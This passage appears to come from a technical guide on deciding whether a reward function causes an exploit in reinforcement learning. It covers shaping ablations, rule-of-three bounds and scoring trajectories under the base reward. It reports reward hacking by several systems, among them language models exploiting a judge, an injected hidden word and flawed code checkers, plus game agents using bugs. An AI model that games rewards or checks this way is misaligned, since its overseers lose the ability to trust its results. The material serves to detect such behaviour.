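An agent that is already good at its task can also learn less from an exploit it does find. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs, with the model training on hard problems in one run and easy problems in the other. In seven pairs the model exploited the judge only on the hard problems, and in no pair did it do so only on the easy ones. GRPO compares responses within a group, so a successful exploit barely stands out on easy problems, where most responses already succeed without exploiting the judge. On hard problems it carried about 2.6 times as much weight. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap.

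The ablation is informative only if the retrained agent learns the intended task, but an agent that has learned the task has largely stopped looking for alternatives, so it may miss an exploit that still exists. Competent agents can still turn to cheating. Some of the models in *Countdown-Code* gave up correct solutions for cheating once cheating had taken hold.

### Shaping as guidance

Bahrpeyma summarises a result by Wiewiora on potential-based shaping. A greedy or ε-greedy tabular Q-learner that trains with a potential Φ and initial estimates of zero behaves just like one that trains without the potential but starts with the estimate Φ(s) for every action in state s. The potential thus acts as a first guess at how good each state is, which steers the agent until experience corrects that guess.

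If the designer removes a potential-based shaping reward F and the exploit disappears, the invariance theorem rules out a change of incentive, provided its conditions hold. Once the designer has also ruled out side effects such as a change in the scale of the rewards, the likely explanation is that the agent no longer finds the exploit without F to guide it. Removing the shaping reward from Osei's cleaning robot could well mislead in this way, because the robot needed shaping to find the rug at all.

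The theorem does not cover how fast or in which direction the agent will search. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) analyses this using an algorithm that explores by optimism. For each action, the agent keeps an upper estimate, which is the return it expects plus a bonus that shrinks as it tries the action more often. It always takes the action with the highest upper estimate, so it keeps trying an unfamiliar action until that action's estimate falls below another's.

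Their version, UCBVI-Shaped, also gets a rough guess Ṽ(s) at the best return available from each state. It uses the guess to scale the bonuses, so that the agent spends less effort on states that look poor. It also caps the estimated value of every state at βṼ(s), where the factor β allows for error in the guess. For an action with reward r that leads to state s′, the upper estimate then sinks towards

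r + βṼ(s′)

If this is lower than the best return from the current state by Δ, the agent will drop the action within O((βṼ_max/Δ)²) tries, where Ṽ_max is the largest guess for any state. It also stops visiting any state that it can reach only through dropped actions.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the agent starts in the middle and the goal lies on one side. An optimistic agent explores nearly the whole maze without guidance, but soon ignores the half without the goal if it is given a good guess. In their simulations, shaping helped a lot in a corridor that ran both ways from the start, and much less in one where the agent could only go towards the goal. Very inaccurate guesses slowed learning in the corridors.

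The algorithm is useful here because it never adds Ṽ to the reward. It separates guidance from payment, which an ordinary shaping term combines.

It also shows how shaping can hide an exploit. The analysis requires that the true best return from a state never exceed βṼ(s). A designer who doesn't know about an exploit can easily break this condition. If the exploit is at the far end of the half of the maze thought to be empty, the designer will give that half a low value, and the agent will abandon it before reaching the exploit. Removing the shaping could then reveal the exploit. Something like this may have happened with the StarCraft agents, which ran away from the area they controlled when trained without shaping, although the shaping term may simply have made fighting more rewarding.

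Klissarov and colleagues' *Motif* (2023) describes agents trained to find the Oracle, a character deep in the NetHack dungeon. The base reward registered success when a character next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The shaping reward came from a language model's preferences about which game messages indicated progress. With both rewards, the agent succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. No earlier method had made progress on this task without human demonstrations.

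But the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns before it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold, ate it and began to hallucinate, which made other monsters change their appearance. Then it stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster happened to look like the Oracle.

The agent trained on the base reward alone never discovered this routine. Klissarov and colleagues call the case "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards produced bad behaviour together although each led to acceptable behaviour separately. That description slightly understates the flaw in the base reward, which would have rewarded a hallucinated Oracle even without the shaping term. The shaping term supplied the survival skills needed to get there and may also have rewarded some steps on the way, so the case doesn't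 cleanly separate helping the agent find the exploit from rewarding it for the exploit.

When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the language model's instructions, keeping the meaning almost the same, the new shaping term led the agent down the dungeon to the real Oracle. The flaw in the base reward was still there. Dharna and colleagues warn in their account of the case that a more capable search may uncover exploits that earlier methods missed.

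The presence of an exploit can also be misleading, because the base reward may favour intended behaviour that the agent hasn't discovered. Dharna and colleagues also describe an OpenAI agent that learned to play Minecraft from videos of human players and then trained further with rewards for obtaining items. It found a glitch in the recipe book that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted. The reward counted the item, but the agent couldn't use it, so it never made a pickaxe or earned the larger rewards that come later. Another agent, which had learned only from the first few minutes of human games, where players reliably make the basic tools, avoided this problem under the same reward. The researchers attributed this to the stronger habit it already had of crafting things properly.

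## How much a run without the exploit proves

If the agent retrained on R doesn't show the exploit, the designer can calculate how much this lowers the probability that R favours it. The answer depends on how likely retraining was to find the exploit if R did favour it. That chance is often small, and the designer is then almost as uncertain as before.

### The rule of three

Suppose that every try has the same chance p of producing the exploit, independently of the others. The chance that K tries all come up empty is (1 − p)ᴷ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

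(1 − p)ᴷ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives K ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/K

This is the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand about medical trials in which no patient had a given side effect.

In the dock-and-counter task, five runs of 100,000 episodes without a visit to the counter put the rate of visits below 3/500,000, or 6 in a million. But a random agent reaches the counter only about once in a million episodes, so this bound doesn't rule out anything the designer was worried about. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one visit (the power of the test), a random agent would need about 3.1 million episodes (3 × 1,048,576). An ε-greedy agent that already prefers the dock would need about 31 million.

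The rule covers one exploit that the designer named in advance. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, deal with the case where many different things could have turned up and didn't. If there are M candidates, a bound that holds for all the unseen ones at once is

ln(M/0.05)/K

With one candidate the bound is the rule of three again, 3/K, and with 100 it is 7.6/K, so a list 100 times longer makes the bound only about 2.5 times larger. The designer has to fix the list beforehand, because replacing M afterwards with the number of candidates that didn't turn up makes the bound too tight. If the list is infinite, Colombi and colleagues prove that no useful bound can depend on the number of tries alone; it must also use the pattern of what did turn up. Nobody can list every exploit of a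 reward in advance, so an ablation in which no exploit appears is evidence about the exploit the designer was looking for and much weaker evidence about R in general.

### From a bound to odds

A bound on the exploit's rate doesn't answer the designer's question, which is whether R favours the exploit. For that, Kaur gives a formula that applies to any test with an empty result. Let q₁ be the chance that a run shows the exploit if R favours it, and q₀ the chance if R doesn't. After n independent runs without the exploit, the odds that R is at fault change by a factor of

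[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

In variant A of the dock-and-counter task, where R favours the counter, a random agent has a 9.1 per cent chance of reaching the counter within 100,000 episodes. If one visit is enough to convert the agent, q₁ = 0.091. In variant B, an agent that reaches the counter goes back to the dock, so q₀ = 0. The factor for five empty runs is 0.909⁵, or 0.62, which favours B over A by 1.6 to 1. A designer who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the probability of a faulty base reward at 0.62/1.62, or 38 per cent.

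The table repeats the calculation for other values of q₁, keeping q₀ at zero.

| Chance that a run shows the exploit if R favours it | Odds in favour of a sound R from five empty runs | Probability of a faulty R, starting from 50% | Empty runs needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95% (ε-greedy agent that knows the dock) | 1.05 to 1 | 49% | 315 |
| 9.1% (random agent) | 1.6 to 1 | 38% | 32 |
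| 30% | 6 to 1 | 14% | 9 |
| 50% | 32 to 1 | 3% | 5 |
| 90% | 100,000 to 1 | 0.001% | 2 |

Five seeds can therefore be enough or almost worthless, depending on how likely each run is to find the exploit. Raising that likelihood usually helps more than adding runs. In Kaur's example from safety testing, an expert attack succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the attack fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as getting no harmful answers to about 4,400 fixed prompts, where each prompt would draw a harmful answer from an unsafe model one time in a thousand and from a safe model one time in two thousand.

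The other probability, q₀, isn't always zero. An agent that never finds the intended task may settle on an exploit that R doesn't favour because it earns some reward. Suppose the exploit appears in 90 per cent of runs if R favours it and in 85 per cent if R doesn't. A run without the exploit is then rare either way, and it lowers the odds that R favours the exploit only to two thirds (0.10/0.15) of what they were.

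The designer has to estimate q₁, and can't use the original runs with F to do it, because F guided those agents to the exploit. Kaur recommends a positive control, which in safety testing means trying the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability. The equivalent for an ablation is a version of R under which the exploit certainly earns more than the intended behavior. In the dock-and-counter task, the designer could multiply the counter's reward by ten, train several seeds without F and see how many take up the exploit. The higher reward doesn't make the counter easier to find, because it can't influence an agent that has never reached it. It does make an agent more likely to keep going back after a first visit, so the control will tend to overstate q₁. If none of the control seeds take up the exploit, the ablation had almost no chance of catching it.

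The evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, applied to ablations, if wrongly clearing R is L times as bad as needlessly suspecting it, the designer should clear R only once the odds against a fault reach L to 1. With L = 100 and even odds at the start, that takes 7 runs without the exploit if a fault would give each run a 50 per cent chance of showing it, and 49 if the chance is 9.1 per cent.

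### Why to count seeds instead of episodes

The calculation with 3.1 million episodes treats every episode as an independent try at a constant rate, but in real training each episode changes the policy that produces the next one. An agent that happens to learn the dock in its first hundred episodes will enter the counter route a tenth as often in the remaining 99,900, so those episodes are not independent tries.

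Kaur describes the same problem with human testers. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. An independent second trial has to start again with a different operator or seed and no shared state. Kaur thinks counting these prompts as separate trials is the most likely way to misuse the formula in the tester's favour.

Survey statisticians have a rough correction for samples that come in clusters. They divide the sample size by

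1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the size of a cluster and ρ is the correlation between its members. In a run of 100,000 episodes, even a correlation of 0.001 gives a divisor of about 101. The 500,000 episodes of the five runs would then be worth only about 5,000 independent ones. With a correlation of 1 they would be worth 5. Empty runs don't help to choose between these figures, because ρ measures how alike the results within a run are compared with results across runs, and here every result is the same.

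Counting each seed as one try avoids the problem. The approximation 3/K is poor for so few seeds, so it is better to solve (1 − p)ᴷ = 0.05 exactly. With five empty seeds, p, the chance that a run finds the exploit, could plausibly be as high as 45 per cent. Ten empty seeds lower the bound to 26 per cent, 20 lower it to 14 per cent, and getting below 5 per cent takes 59. These bounds apply only to runs with the same settings and the same length.

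A run without the exploit is also weak evidence if the exploit had little chance to appear. Lyu and colleagues found that once one kind of bogus answer took over a run, it crowded out the others, so each run produced only one or two takeovers. If the retrained agent has settled on a different exploit, the designer can learn very little from its run about the one they were looking for.

### One run in three

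A result on the arcade game Q*bert shows how far runs with the same setup can diverge. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on the game's own score, with no shaping term. They used an evolution strategy, which makes many randomly altered copies of a neural network, lets each copy play, and moves the network towards the copies that scored best, in this case the top 50 of 798 in each round.

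In one run the agent found a bug. After finishing the first level, it jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game didn't move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues couldn't explain why the game did this.

Three agents trained with this method, for the equivalent of five hours each on 800 processors, had mean scores of 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137, so only one of them can have been using the bug much. After the equivalent of one hour, none of the three scored above 8,000. Three runs with a different evolution strategy reached at most 12,775 in five hours. The game and its scoring were the same in all these runs, and using the bug was always worth far more than playing without it.

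If each run has a one in three chance of finding the bug, an ablation with five seeds would miss it 13 per cent of the time, and one with three seeds 30 per cent. But one success in three runs gives only a very rough estimate of that chance, with an exact 95 per cent interval from about 1 per cent to 91 per cent.

Even the agent that had learned the bug didn't always trigger it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the agent in 30 games that differed only in a short random delay at the start, and it scored poorly in 22 of them. Someone who watched five games would have had a 21 per cent chance of seeing nothing unusual. This is another reason to log exploits throughout training instead of judging by a few games at the end.

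### Rare exploits and short runs

Nobody knew about the Q*bert bug in advance, but researchers can plant a rare exploit and watch it from the start. The AI company Prime Intellect describes experiments of this kind in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). A language model with 1 billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward if the story contained a certain word, which the prompt never mentioned. Prime Intellect repeated the experiment with six words and recorded how often the model used each one before this training, and how many training steps it took for half of the stories to contain it.

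| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The reward favoured the word in all six cases, so an agent that never used it would have failed to discover the exploit. A 30-step run would have revealed "midnight" but quite possibly not "copper" or "ocean". Usage of "Tuesday" was just under one half when training ended at step 100. In related experiments with the word "silver", usage stayed near zero for a long time and then rose to about half within roughly 20 steps. If "Tuesday" rose at a similar pace, a designer who had stopped at step 75 would have seen almost no use of it and might have concluded that the reward was sound.

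The same figures show that an upper bound on a word's frequency may offer little reassurance. They are all multiples of 1 in 640, so Prime Intellect probably measured them on 640 stories, and "Tuesday" probably appeared in just one. If a word had appeared in none, the rule of three would have put its frequency below 0.47 per cent, but "ocean" had that frequency and took over in 44 steps.

Prime Intellect goes further than the experiment supports when it concludes that no level of rarity is safe because training amplifies anything the model produces at all. With 128 responses per step, a run of 100 steps contains 12,800 responses, and a word would need a frequency of about 0.023 per cent to have a 95 per cent chance of appearing even once. An exploit a thousand times rarer would almost certainly not appear in a run of that length, and training can't amplify what the model never produces. For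 a designer with a fixed budget, there is therefore a frequency below which an exploit is unlikely to appear, and that frequency depends on the budget.

The number of samples needed for training to reinforce an exploit also varies. In the forest stories, "Tuesday" first appeared in about one story every five steps and still became common. Lyu and colleagues saw no takeover below about two accepted samples per step. Every forest story containing the word received the hidden reward, and the two experiments also differed in their models and settings, so neither figure can safely be applied to another system.

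### How far the starting frequency predicts the outcome

Prime Intellect also claims that the starting frequency predicts how fast an exploit emerges. Deng and colleagues cite that work but disagree, because in their programming runs a higher initial rate of exploits did not reliably make the exploit take over sooner. Their 325 runs covered 33 recipes, two model sizes and two loopholes. The first loophole was the self-written tests, and the second let the model hard-code the answers to the examples in the problem. For the first, they measured the initial rate by sampling every problem 1,024 times before training.

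Prime Intellect kept the model and the recipe fixed and changed the word, while Deng and colleagues compared different starting models, and different recipes for the same model. It is quite possible that the more common of two exploits prevails within one recipe, as Lyu and colleagues also found, but that the frequency of a single exploit does little to predict when it emerges in another recipe.

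Prime Intellect's other experiments support this reading. In these, the model had to satisfy a list of writing rules, and the hidden reward was always for the word "silver". When the model earned the visible reward only by satisfying every rule at once, which it almost never managed, "silver" took over after 38 steps. With the same starting model and hidden reward, but only seven of the rules and credit for each one satisfied, it took 77 steps. Prime Intellect suggests that an exploit spreads faster when the visible task gives the model nothing to learn from, because it is either too hard or already mastered. A model of 3 billion parameters used "silver" in half its responses by step 66 with no extra instruction. Surprisingly, it didn't get there within 100 steps when told that it could optimise for any scoring pattern, although this amounted to permission to cheat.

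Even within the forest experiment, the prediction is unreliable at frequencies below 1 per cent, where it matters most. Above 1 per cent, each doubling of the frequency saved about three steps. Prime Intellect describes the relationship as flattening below that, but "Tuesday" was half as frequent as "copper" and took more than twice as long. Each of these frequencies is based on only one or two occurrences, and only one time is reported for each word, so neither the flattening nor the sharp increase deserves much weight.

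The number of attempts per problem also matters in an ablation. Deng and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 attempts, and found that more attempts could make the takeover happen earlier. They attribute this to a larger sample being more likely to contain a rare exploit, which training then reinforces. If someone runs the ablation with fewer attempts per problem to save money, the exploit may not appear for that reason alone.

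Repeated runs of the same recipe also gave different results. The 23.5 per cent error in predicting the takeover from five earlier runs is an average over eight recipes. The error was 45 per cent for a recipe that put the problems most prone to exploits last, and exactly zero for the recipe with the lowest learning rate. The zero probably means that the exploit never took over in any of that recipe's ten runs, since Deng and colleagues record the final step as the time of takeover in such cases. If so, an exploit that dominated training under the same reward at a higher learning rate did not develop in any of the ten runs.

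Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to predict these differences without training the model each time. For every problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, an exploit and any other outcome. At each step, it samples outcomes and updates the probabilities using rules fitted to real runs. An exploit on one problem can raise the probability of exploits on others. Repeating the simulation gives a distribution of takeover times.

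The simulator was fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and tested on eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter one. Its predictions of the median takeover time were off by 11.3 per cent on average, less than half the error of estimates from five real runs. The ten small runs took about 133 hours on one graphics processor, and a single run of the larger model takes about 49. A designer could use such a simulator to choose a training budget long enough for the exploit to appear. However, the simulator has to be fitted to runs in which the exploit occurs, and there are none for R if the exploit hasn't appeared in any run so far.

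### Estimating rates too small to observe

If an exploit is too rare to appear in an ordinary sample, the designer can still try to estimate its probability by importance sampling. The method draws samples from a different policy that produces the exploit often, and then corrects for the difference. If p(y) is the probability of a sample y under the policy of interest and q(y) its probability under the substitute, the estimate from m samples is

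(1/m) Σ E(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

where E(yᵢ) is 1 if sample i contains the exploit and 0 otherwise.

In the dock-and-counter task, the substitute could be an agent that takes each of the ten correct actions towards the counter with probability 0.9. It reaches the counter in 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of episodes. A random agent takes each action with probability 0.25, so each success gets a weight of (0.25/0.9)¹⁰, or about 2.7 in a million. Multiplying the two gives 0.95 in a million, which is the random agent's true chance of reaching the counter. A thousand episodes with the substitute are enough to estimate this to within about 4 per cent, while counting the random agent's own successes would take hundreds of millions.

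The example is easy because there is only one route to the counter and the designer knows it. Suppose there were a second, shorter route that the substitute agent hardly ever took. The estimate would still be right on average, because the rare episodes that used this route would get enormous weights. But a sample of a thousand episodes would probably include none of them, and the estimate would then be much too low.

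EleutherAI, a research group, faced this problem in 2026 with a language model that was learning to exploit flawed checkers of computer programs. It trained the model on worked examples of exploits rather than by reinforcement learning, which made the learning curve more predictable. To get samples rich in exploits, it trained a second copy on exploits without any written reasoning and then let this copy reason. It inserted the opening words of that reasoning at the start of the first model's answer, which steered the model towards an exploit. It calculated the weight by comparing how likely each model was to write those words unprompted. EleutherAI then checked the estimates by counting exploits in ordinary samples, 64 per problem at the early stages.

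| Saved stage of training | Estimated exploit rate | Counted exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The early estimates were too low by a factor of roughly a hundred to a hundred thousand. They often depended on fewer than ten successful exploits with very different weights. The later estimates were closer but still noisy, and one put a probability at 140 per cent. By then, exploits were common enough to count directly.

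In most of the early exploits, the model set out to solve the problem and produced code that happened to exploit the checker. At stage 15, 62.5 per cent of exploits had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" anywhere in the model's reasoning, compared with 16.7 per cent at stage 44. The substitute samples missed these accidental exploits because their inserted reasoning was deliberate from the first few words.

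An estimate that is too low would falsely reassure someone who wants to certify that training is unlikely to produce an exploit, but it makes a designer running an ablation too cautious. If an exploit has a true rate of 0.029 per cent, a training run with 10,000 samples has about a 95 per cent chance of containing it at least once, so its absence from the logs would be informative. A designer who trusted the importance-sampling estimate would put that chance at 3 in 100,000 and dismiss a run without the exploit as worthless. The estimate is best read as a rough lower limit, so a high one is a reason to take such a run seriously, but a low one doesn't show whether the run is informative.

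EleutherAI had more success with the trend in the estimates. The size of the rise over the first few stages perfectly separated 6 cases in which exploits later became common from 10 in which they didn't. But 8 of those 10 came from models that had never trained on exploits, so the test was much easier than predicting the outcome of a single reinforcement learning run.

### What to report

A report of an empty ablation should give the number of seeds, the budget of each, the number of exploit samples in the logs, and the resulting bound. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarising medical studies, recommends reporting similar details when no patient has had a side effect: the number of patients, the length of the study, and how thoroughly anyone looked. In an ablation, showing how thorough the search was means testing the detector on known exploits. If it catches only 80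 per cent of them, the bound on a rare exploit's rate per episode rises by a quarter.

The number of exploit samples is the figure most likely to be omitted, and it can change what the result means. A run that ends without the exploit is good evidence that R doesn't favour it if the agent used the counter a thousand times and then went back to the dock, but the run hardly tests R if the agent never reached the counter. If the count is small but not zero, the designer should extend the run before drawing a conclusion.

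The count also needs a clear unit. Kaur cites Anthropic's published safety results for Claude 2, which gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the published results don't include the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users. In an ablation, "three exploits" could similarly mean three episodes, three steps within one episode, or three seeds.

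Finally, the designer should report q₁, the chance that a run would have shown the exploit if R favoured it, and how they estimated it. For the dock-and-counter task, they would report that five seeds were trained on R alone for 100,000 episodes each, that all five learned to reach the dock, and that the logs contain no visit to the counter. At 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 45 per cent of such runs would take up the exploit. If R did favour it, each run had at most a 9.1 per cent chance of finding it, so the five runs favour a sound base reward by no more than 1.6 to 1.

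## Scoring the exploit under the base reward

The designer of the dock-and-counter task learned very little from five retrained agents, because none of them reached the counter. The original agent, trained with the shaping term F, went there all the time. The designer can take its recorded trajectories, add up only the base reward R, and compare the total with that of a trip to the dock. This needs no retraining, and it works however hard the exploit is to find, because the original agent has already found it.

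### The returns at the dock and the counter

Let the dock give a single reward of 10. Let the counter give 1 per step in variant A and 0.5 per step in variant B, with γ = 0.95 and no time limit. The dock's reward comes with the fourth action, so it is worth

10 × 0.95³ = 8.57

The counter first gives a reward on the eleventh step and then continues for ever. In variant A, its return is

0.95¹⁰ + 0.95¹¹ + … = 0.95¹⁰/(1 − 0.95) = 11.97

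In variant B it is half that, 5.99. The shaping term adds 0.5 for each of the ten steps to the counter, or 4.01 after discounting.

| Behaviour | Return under R | Return from F | Return under R + F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 8.57 | 0 | 8.57 |
| Counter, variant A | 11.97 | 4.01 | 15.99 |
| Counter, variant B | 5.99 | 4.01 | 10.00 |

With F added to R, the counter scores higher than the dock in both variants. Under R alone, it scores higher in A but lower in B. Comparing the scores under R alone therefore distinguishes the variants, whereas the ablation usually gave the same result for both.

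The same comparison can identify a bad reward before anyone trains on it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared an imagined drive in which the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Of the nine published reward functions for which they could calculate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher return. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how this happens. A car that earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for crashing ends up with 3, while the parked car gets 0.

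When an exploit has already appeared in training, Knox and colleagues suggest editing the trajectory just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then scoring both versions. If the original gets the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. The small edit keeps unrelated differences, such as clumsier driving, out of the comparison.

People are not very good at judging a reward function by reading it. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid task about eating and drinking. The practitioners, who could also watch 12 trajectories ranked from best to worst, picked the reward function that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. When they also saw a score for how closely each function's returns reproduced the ranking, they picked correctly 93 per cent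 of the time.

### Running the comparison

1. During the shaped run, save whatever R takes as input at each step, usually the state, the action and the next state. If the simulator allows it, save snapshots of its full internal state too.
2. Freeze the exploiting policy. Collect n episodes of it and n episodes of the intended behaviour, in pairs that share a starting state and, where possible, the same random numbers.
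3. Compute R for every step and add it up with the discount factor used in training.
4. Subtract the intended return from the exploit's return in each pair. Report the average difference D with its 95 per cent interval, D ± 1.96 s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. (For fewer than about 30 pairs, replace 1.96 with the slightly larger value from a t-table.)

If R depends only on the saved data, step 3 is just relabelling and needs no simulator. Otherwise the designer has to replay the episodes, and replaying a fixed list of actions is unreliable in a random environment. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) tested the Brute, an algorithm that mostly repeats the best sequence of actions it has found so far. It averaged 6,909 points in the arcade game Asterix. When the game had a 25 per cent chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of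 using the new one, the Brute's average fell to 308. An agent that reacted to the screen dropped only from 3,501 to 3,123. A recorded exploit replayed with random disturbances could fail as badly as the Brute did, and the designer would wrongly conclude that the exploit earns little. It is safer to run the exploiting policy again and let it react.

The shared starting states matter because a trajectory that begins next to the counter makes the exploit look better than it is. They also matter if the reward still contains a potential-based shaping term. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, over an infinite horizon, such shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of two sets of trajectories only if both sets have the same distribution of starting states.

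An exploit's average score must include its failed attempts. If the agent in variant A sometimes slips on the way to the counter and gets nothing, the exploit scores higher on average than the dock only if it succeeds more than 8.57/11.97, or 72 per cent, of the time. Knox and colleagues use the same kind of break-even probability to work out how many crashes are acceptable under a driving reward. Averaging only the games in which the Q*bert bug worked would have made it look almost four times as valuable as it was.

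Slips also add noise. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the exploit returns 9.58 on average, 1.01 more than the dock, but each episode returns either 0 or 11.97. With 20 episodes, the confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 3, and about 90 episodes would be needed to exclude zero. These episodes are independent because the policy is now fixed, and they take far less compute than training another seed.

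### The discount factor and the episode limit

The verdict on variant A depends on γ. The dock and the counter are worth the same when

10γ³ = γ¹⁰/(1 − γ)

which happens at γ ≈ 0.937. Below that, the dock wins. In variant B the two are equal at about 0.962, and above that the counter wins. A designer who scored the trajectories with γ = 0.9 would clear R in both variants, and one who used 0.99 would blame it in both. To explain what the agent had an incentive to do, the designer has to use the γ it trained with.

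It also helps to know how close that γ is to a value where the optimal policy switches. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Feinberg and He, 2026) restates the known result that, for tasks with finitely many states and actions and no time limit, the range of γ from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, each with a constant set of optimal policies. There can be more than one switch between two behaviours, so checking a low and a high value isn't enough. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives an example with a choice between an immediate reward of 10 and a sequence of 0, 50 and −50. The sequence is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72, because a lower γ shrinks the 50 too much and a higher γ lets the −50 cancel most of it.

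Knox distinguishes the discount that is part of the task from the one that only helps the algorithm learn, and recommends no task discount for tasks whose episodes end. Knox and colleagues leave out discounting in their driving comparisons for this reason. If the two discounts differ, the designer should report results under both. Changing γ, without changing R, might remove an exploit that wins only under the training discount.

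Time limits can also reverse the result. With γ = 0.95, the counter in variant A must give 25 rewards before its return exceeds the dock's, so the dock scores higher under R if episodes last 34 steps or fewer, and the counter scores higher if they last longer. Changing the limit can reverse a result repeatedly. *Optimising for the long game* (2025), a paper on energy planning, compares two options whose costs rise at the same pace, with one cost fluctuating around the other. Without discounting, which option is cheaper keeps changing with the year in which the calculation stops.

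Suppose the designer has a recording of the counter that stops after 30 steps. Its rewards add up to 7.68, less than the dock's 8.57. Whether this rules out R as the source of the exploit depends on the purpose of the limit. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish tasks that really end at the limit from tasks where the limit only serves to restart the agent and vary its experience. If the task really ends at the limit, only the rewards within it count. Otherwise, the designer has to add the value of continuing from the last state, discounted to the start. At the counter that is 0.95³⁰ × 20 = 4.29, which brings the total back to 11.97.

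The designer should check which of these the training code does. Pardo and colleagues say that treating a restart as a real ending is a common mistake, and that it changes what the agent has an incentive to learn. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop as far as possible within a time limit, and it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained some distance but would work badly if it had to keep hopping.

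### What a win or a loss proves

R favours the exploit if the best possible exploit earns more than the best possible intended behaviour. The recordings only give a minimum for each, since there may be better examples of both.

If the exploit scores higher under R than every intended trajectory the designer has, that is normally reason enough to suspect R, but a better way of doing the task might still outscore the exploit. The designer can sometimes rule this out by finding an upper limit on what an intended trajectory can earn. Reaching the dock takes at least four steps, so no intended trajectory earns more than 8.57. The exploit in variant A earns more than that, so the reward there is definitely at fault.

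If the exploit loses, R doesn't favour that trajectory, but it may favour a modified version of it. The agent optimised the exploit for R + F, so it may have taken actions that F rewarded and R didn't. An upper limit on what any version can earn under R can help here too. In variant B, the counter never gives more than 0.5 per step and never starts before the eleventh step, so no route to it earns more than 5.99. This shows that R doesn't favour the counter.

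### Searching near the exploit

In most tasks the designer can't write down such a limit and has to look for better variants. Suppose the route to the counter in variant A included an optional eight-step loop, and F rewarded the agent enough to take it. The recorded exploit would then reach the counter after 18 steps and earn 0.95¹⁸/0.05 = 7.94 under R. That is less than the dock earns, so the designer might conclude that R isn't the source of the exploit. But without the loop, the same exploit reaches the counter after 10 steps and earns 11.97.

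A simple search would catch this. The designer restores a snapshot from each point along the exploit, tries a few different actions, lets the exploiting policy take over again, and computes the return under R. The designer then keeps the best version and repeats the search from there. For a 40-step exploit with four actions, trying every sequence of three actions at every step takes 40 × 4³ = 2,560 restarts, or at most about 100,000 simulated steps. That is little compared with the millions of episodes an agent might need to find the counter from scratch. If the trajectory visits the same state twice, the designer can first try cutting out everything in between.

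The search has to optimise R and ignore F, or it will find the same exploit again. It can also stop at a local optimum and miss a much better variant further away. A learning algorithm can search more widely by training from the exploit trajectory. Either way, if the search finds no winning variant, R is less likely to favour the exploit but still might.

Sometimes the search removes the exploit altogether. In Klassen's bicycle row, each lap lowers the return under R by 2, so a trajectory with five laps has a return of 87. The search removes all five laps and ends with the direct ride, which has a return of 97. This gives the designer good evidence that R discourages circling.

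### Exact planning

If the environment is small enough, the designer can calculate the best behaviour under R directly and needn't search. The standard method, value iteration, keeps an estimate V(s) of the best return available from each state and repeatedly replaces it with

max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P(s′|s, a) is the probability of each. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, bounded rewards and a γ below 1 guarantee that this converges.

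The dock-and-counter task has only about 15 states. With all estimates starting at zero, the values after k rounds are the best returns possible in k steps. In variant A, the dock therefore scores higher up to round 34 and the counter scores higher from round 35, the same switch as with the time limit. Stopping at round 30 would therefore give the wrong answer. After about 150 rounds, the estimates are within 0.01 of their final values.

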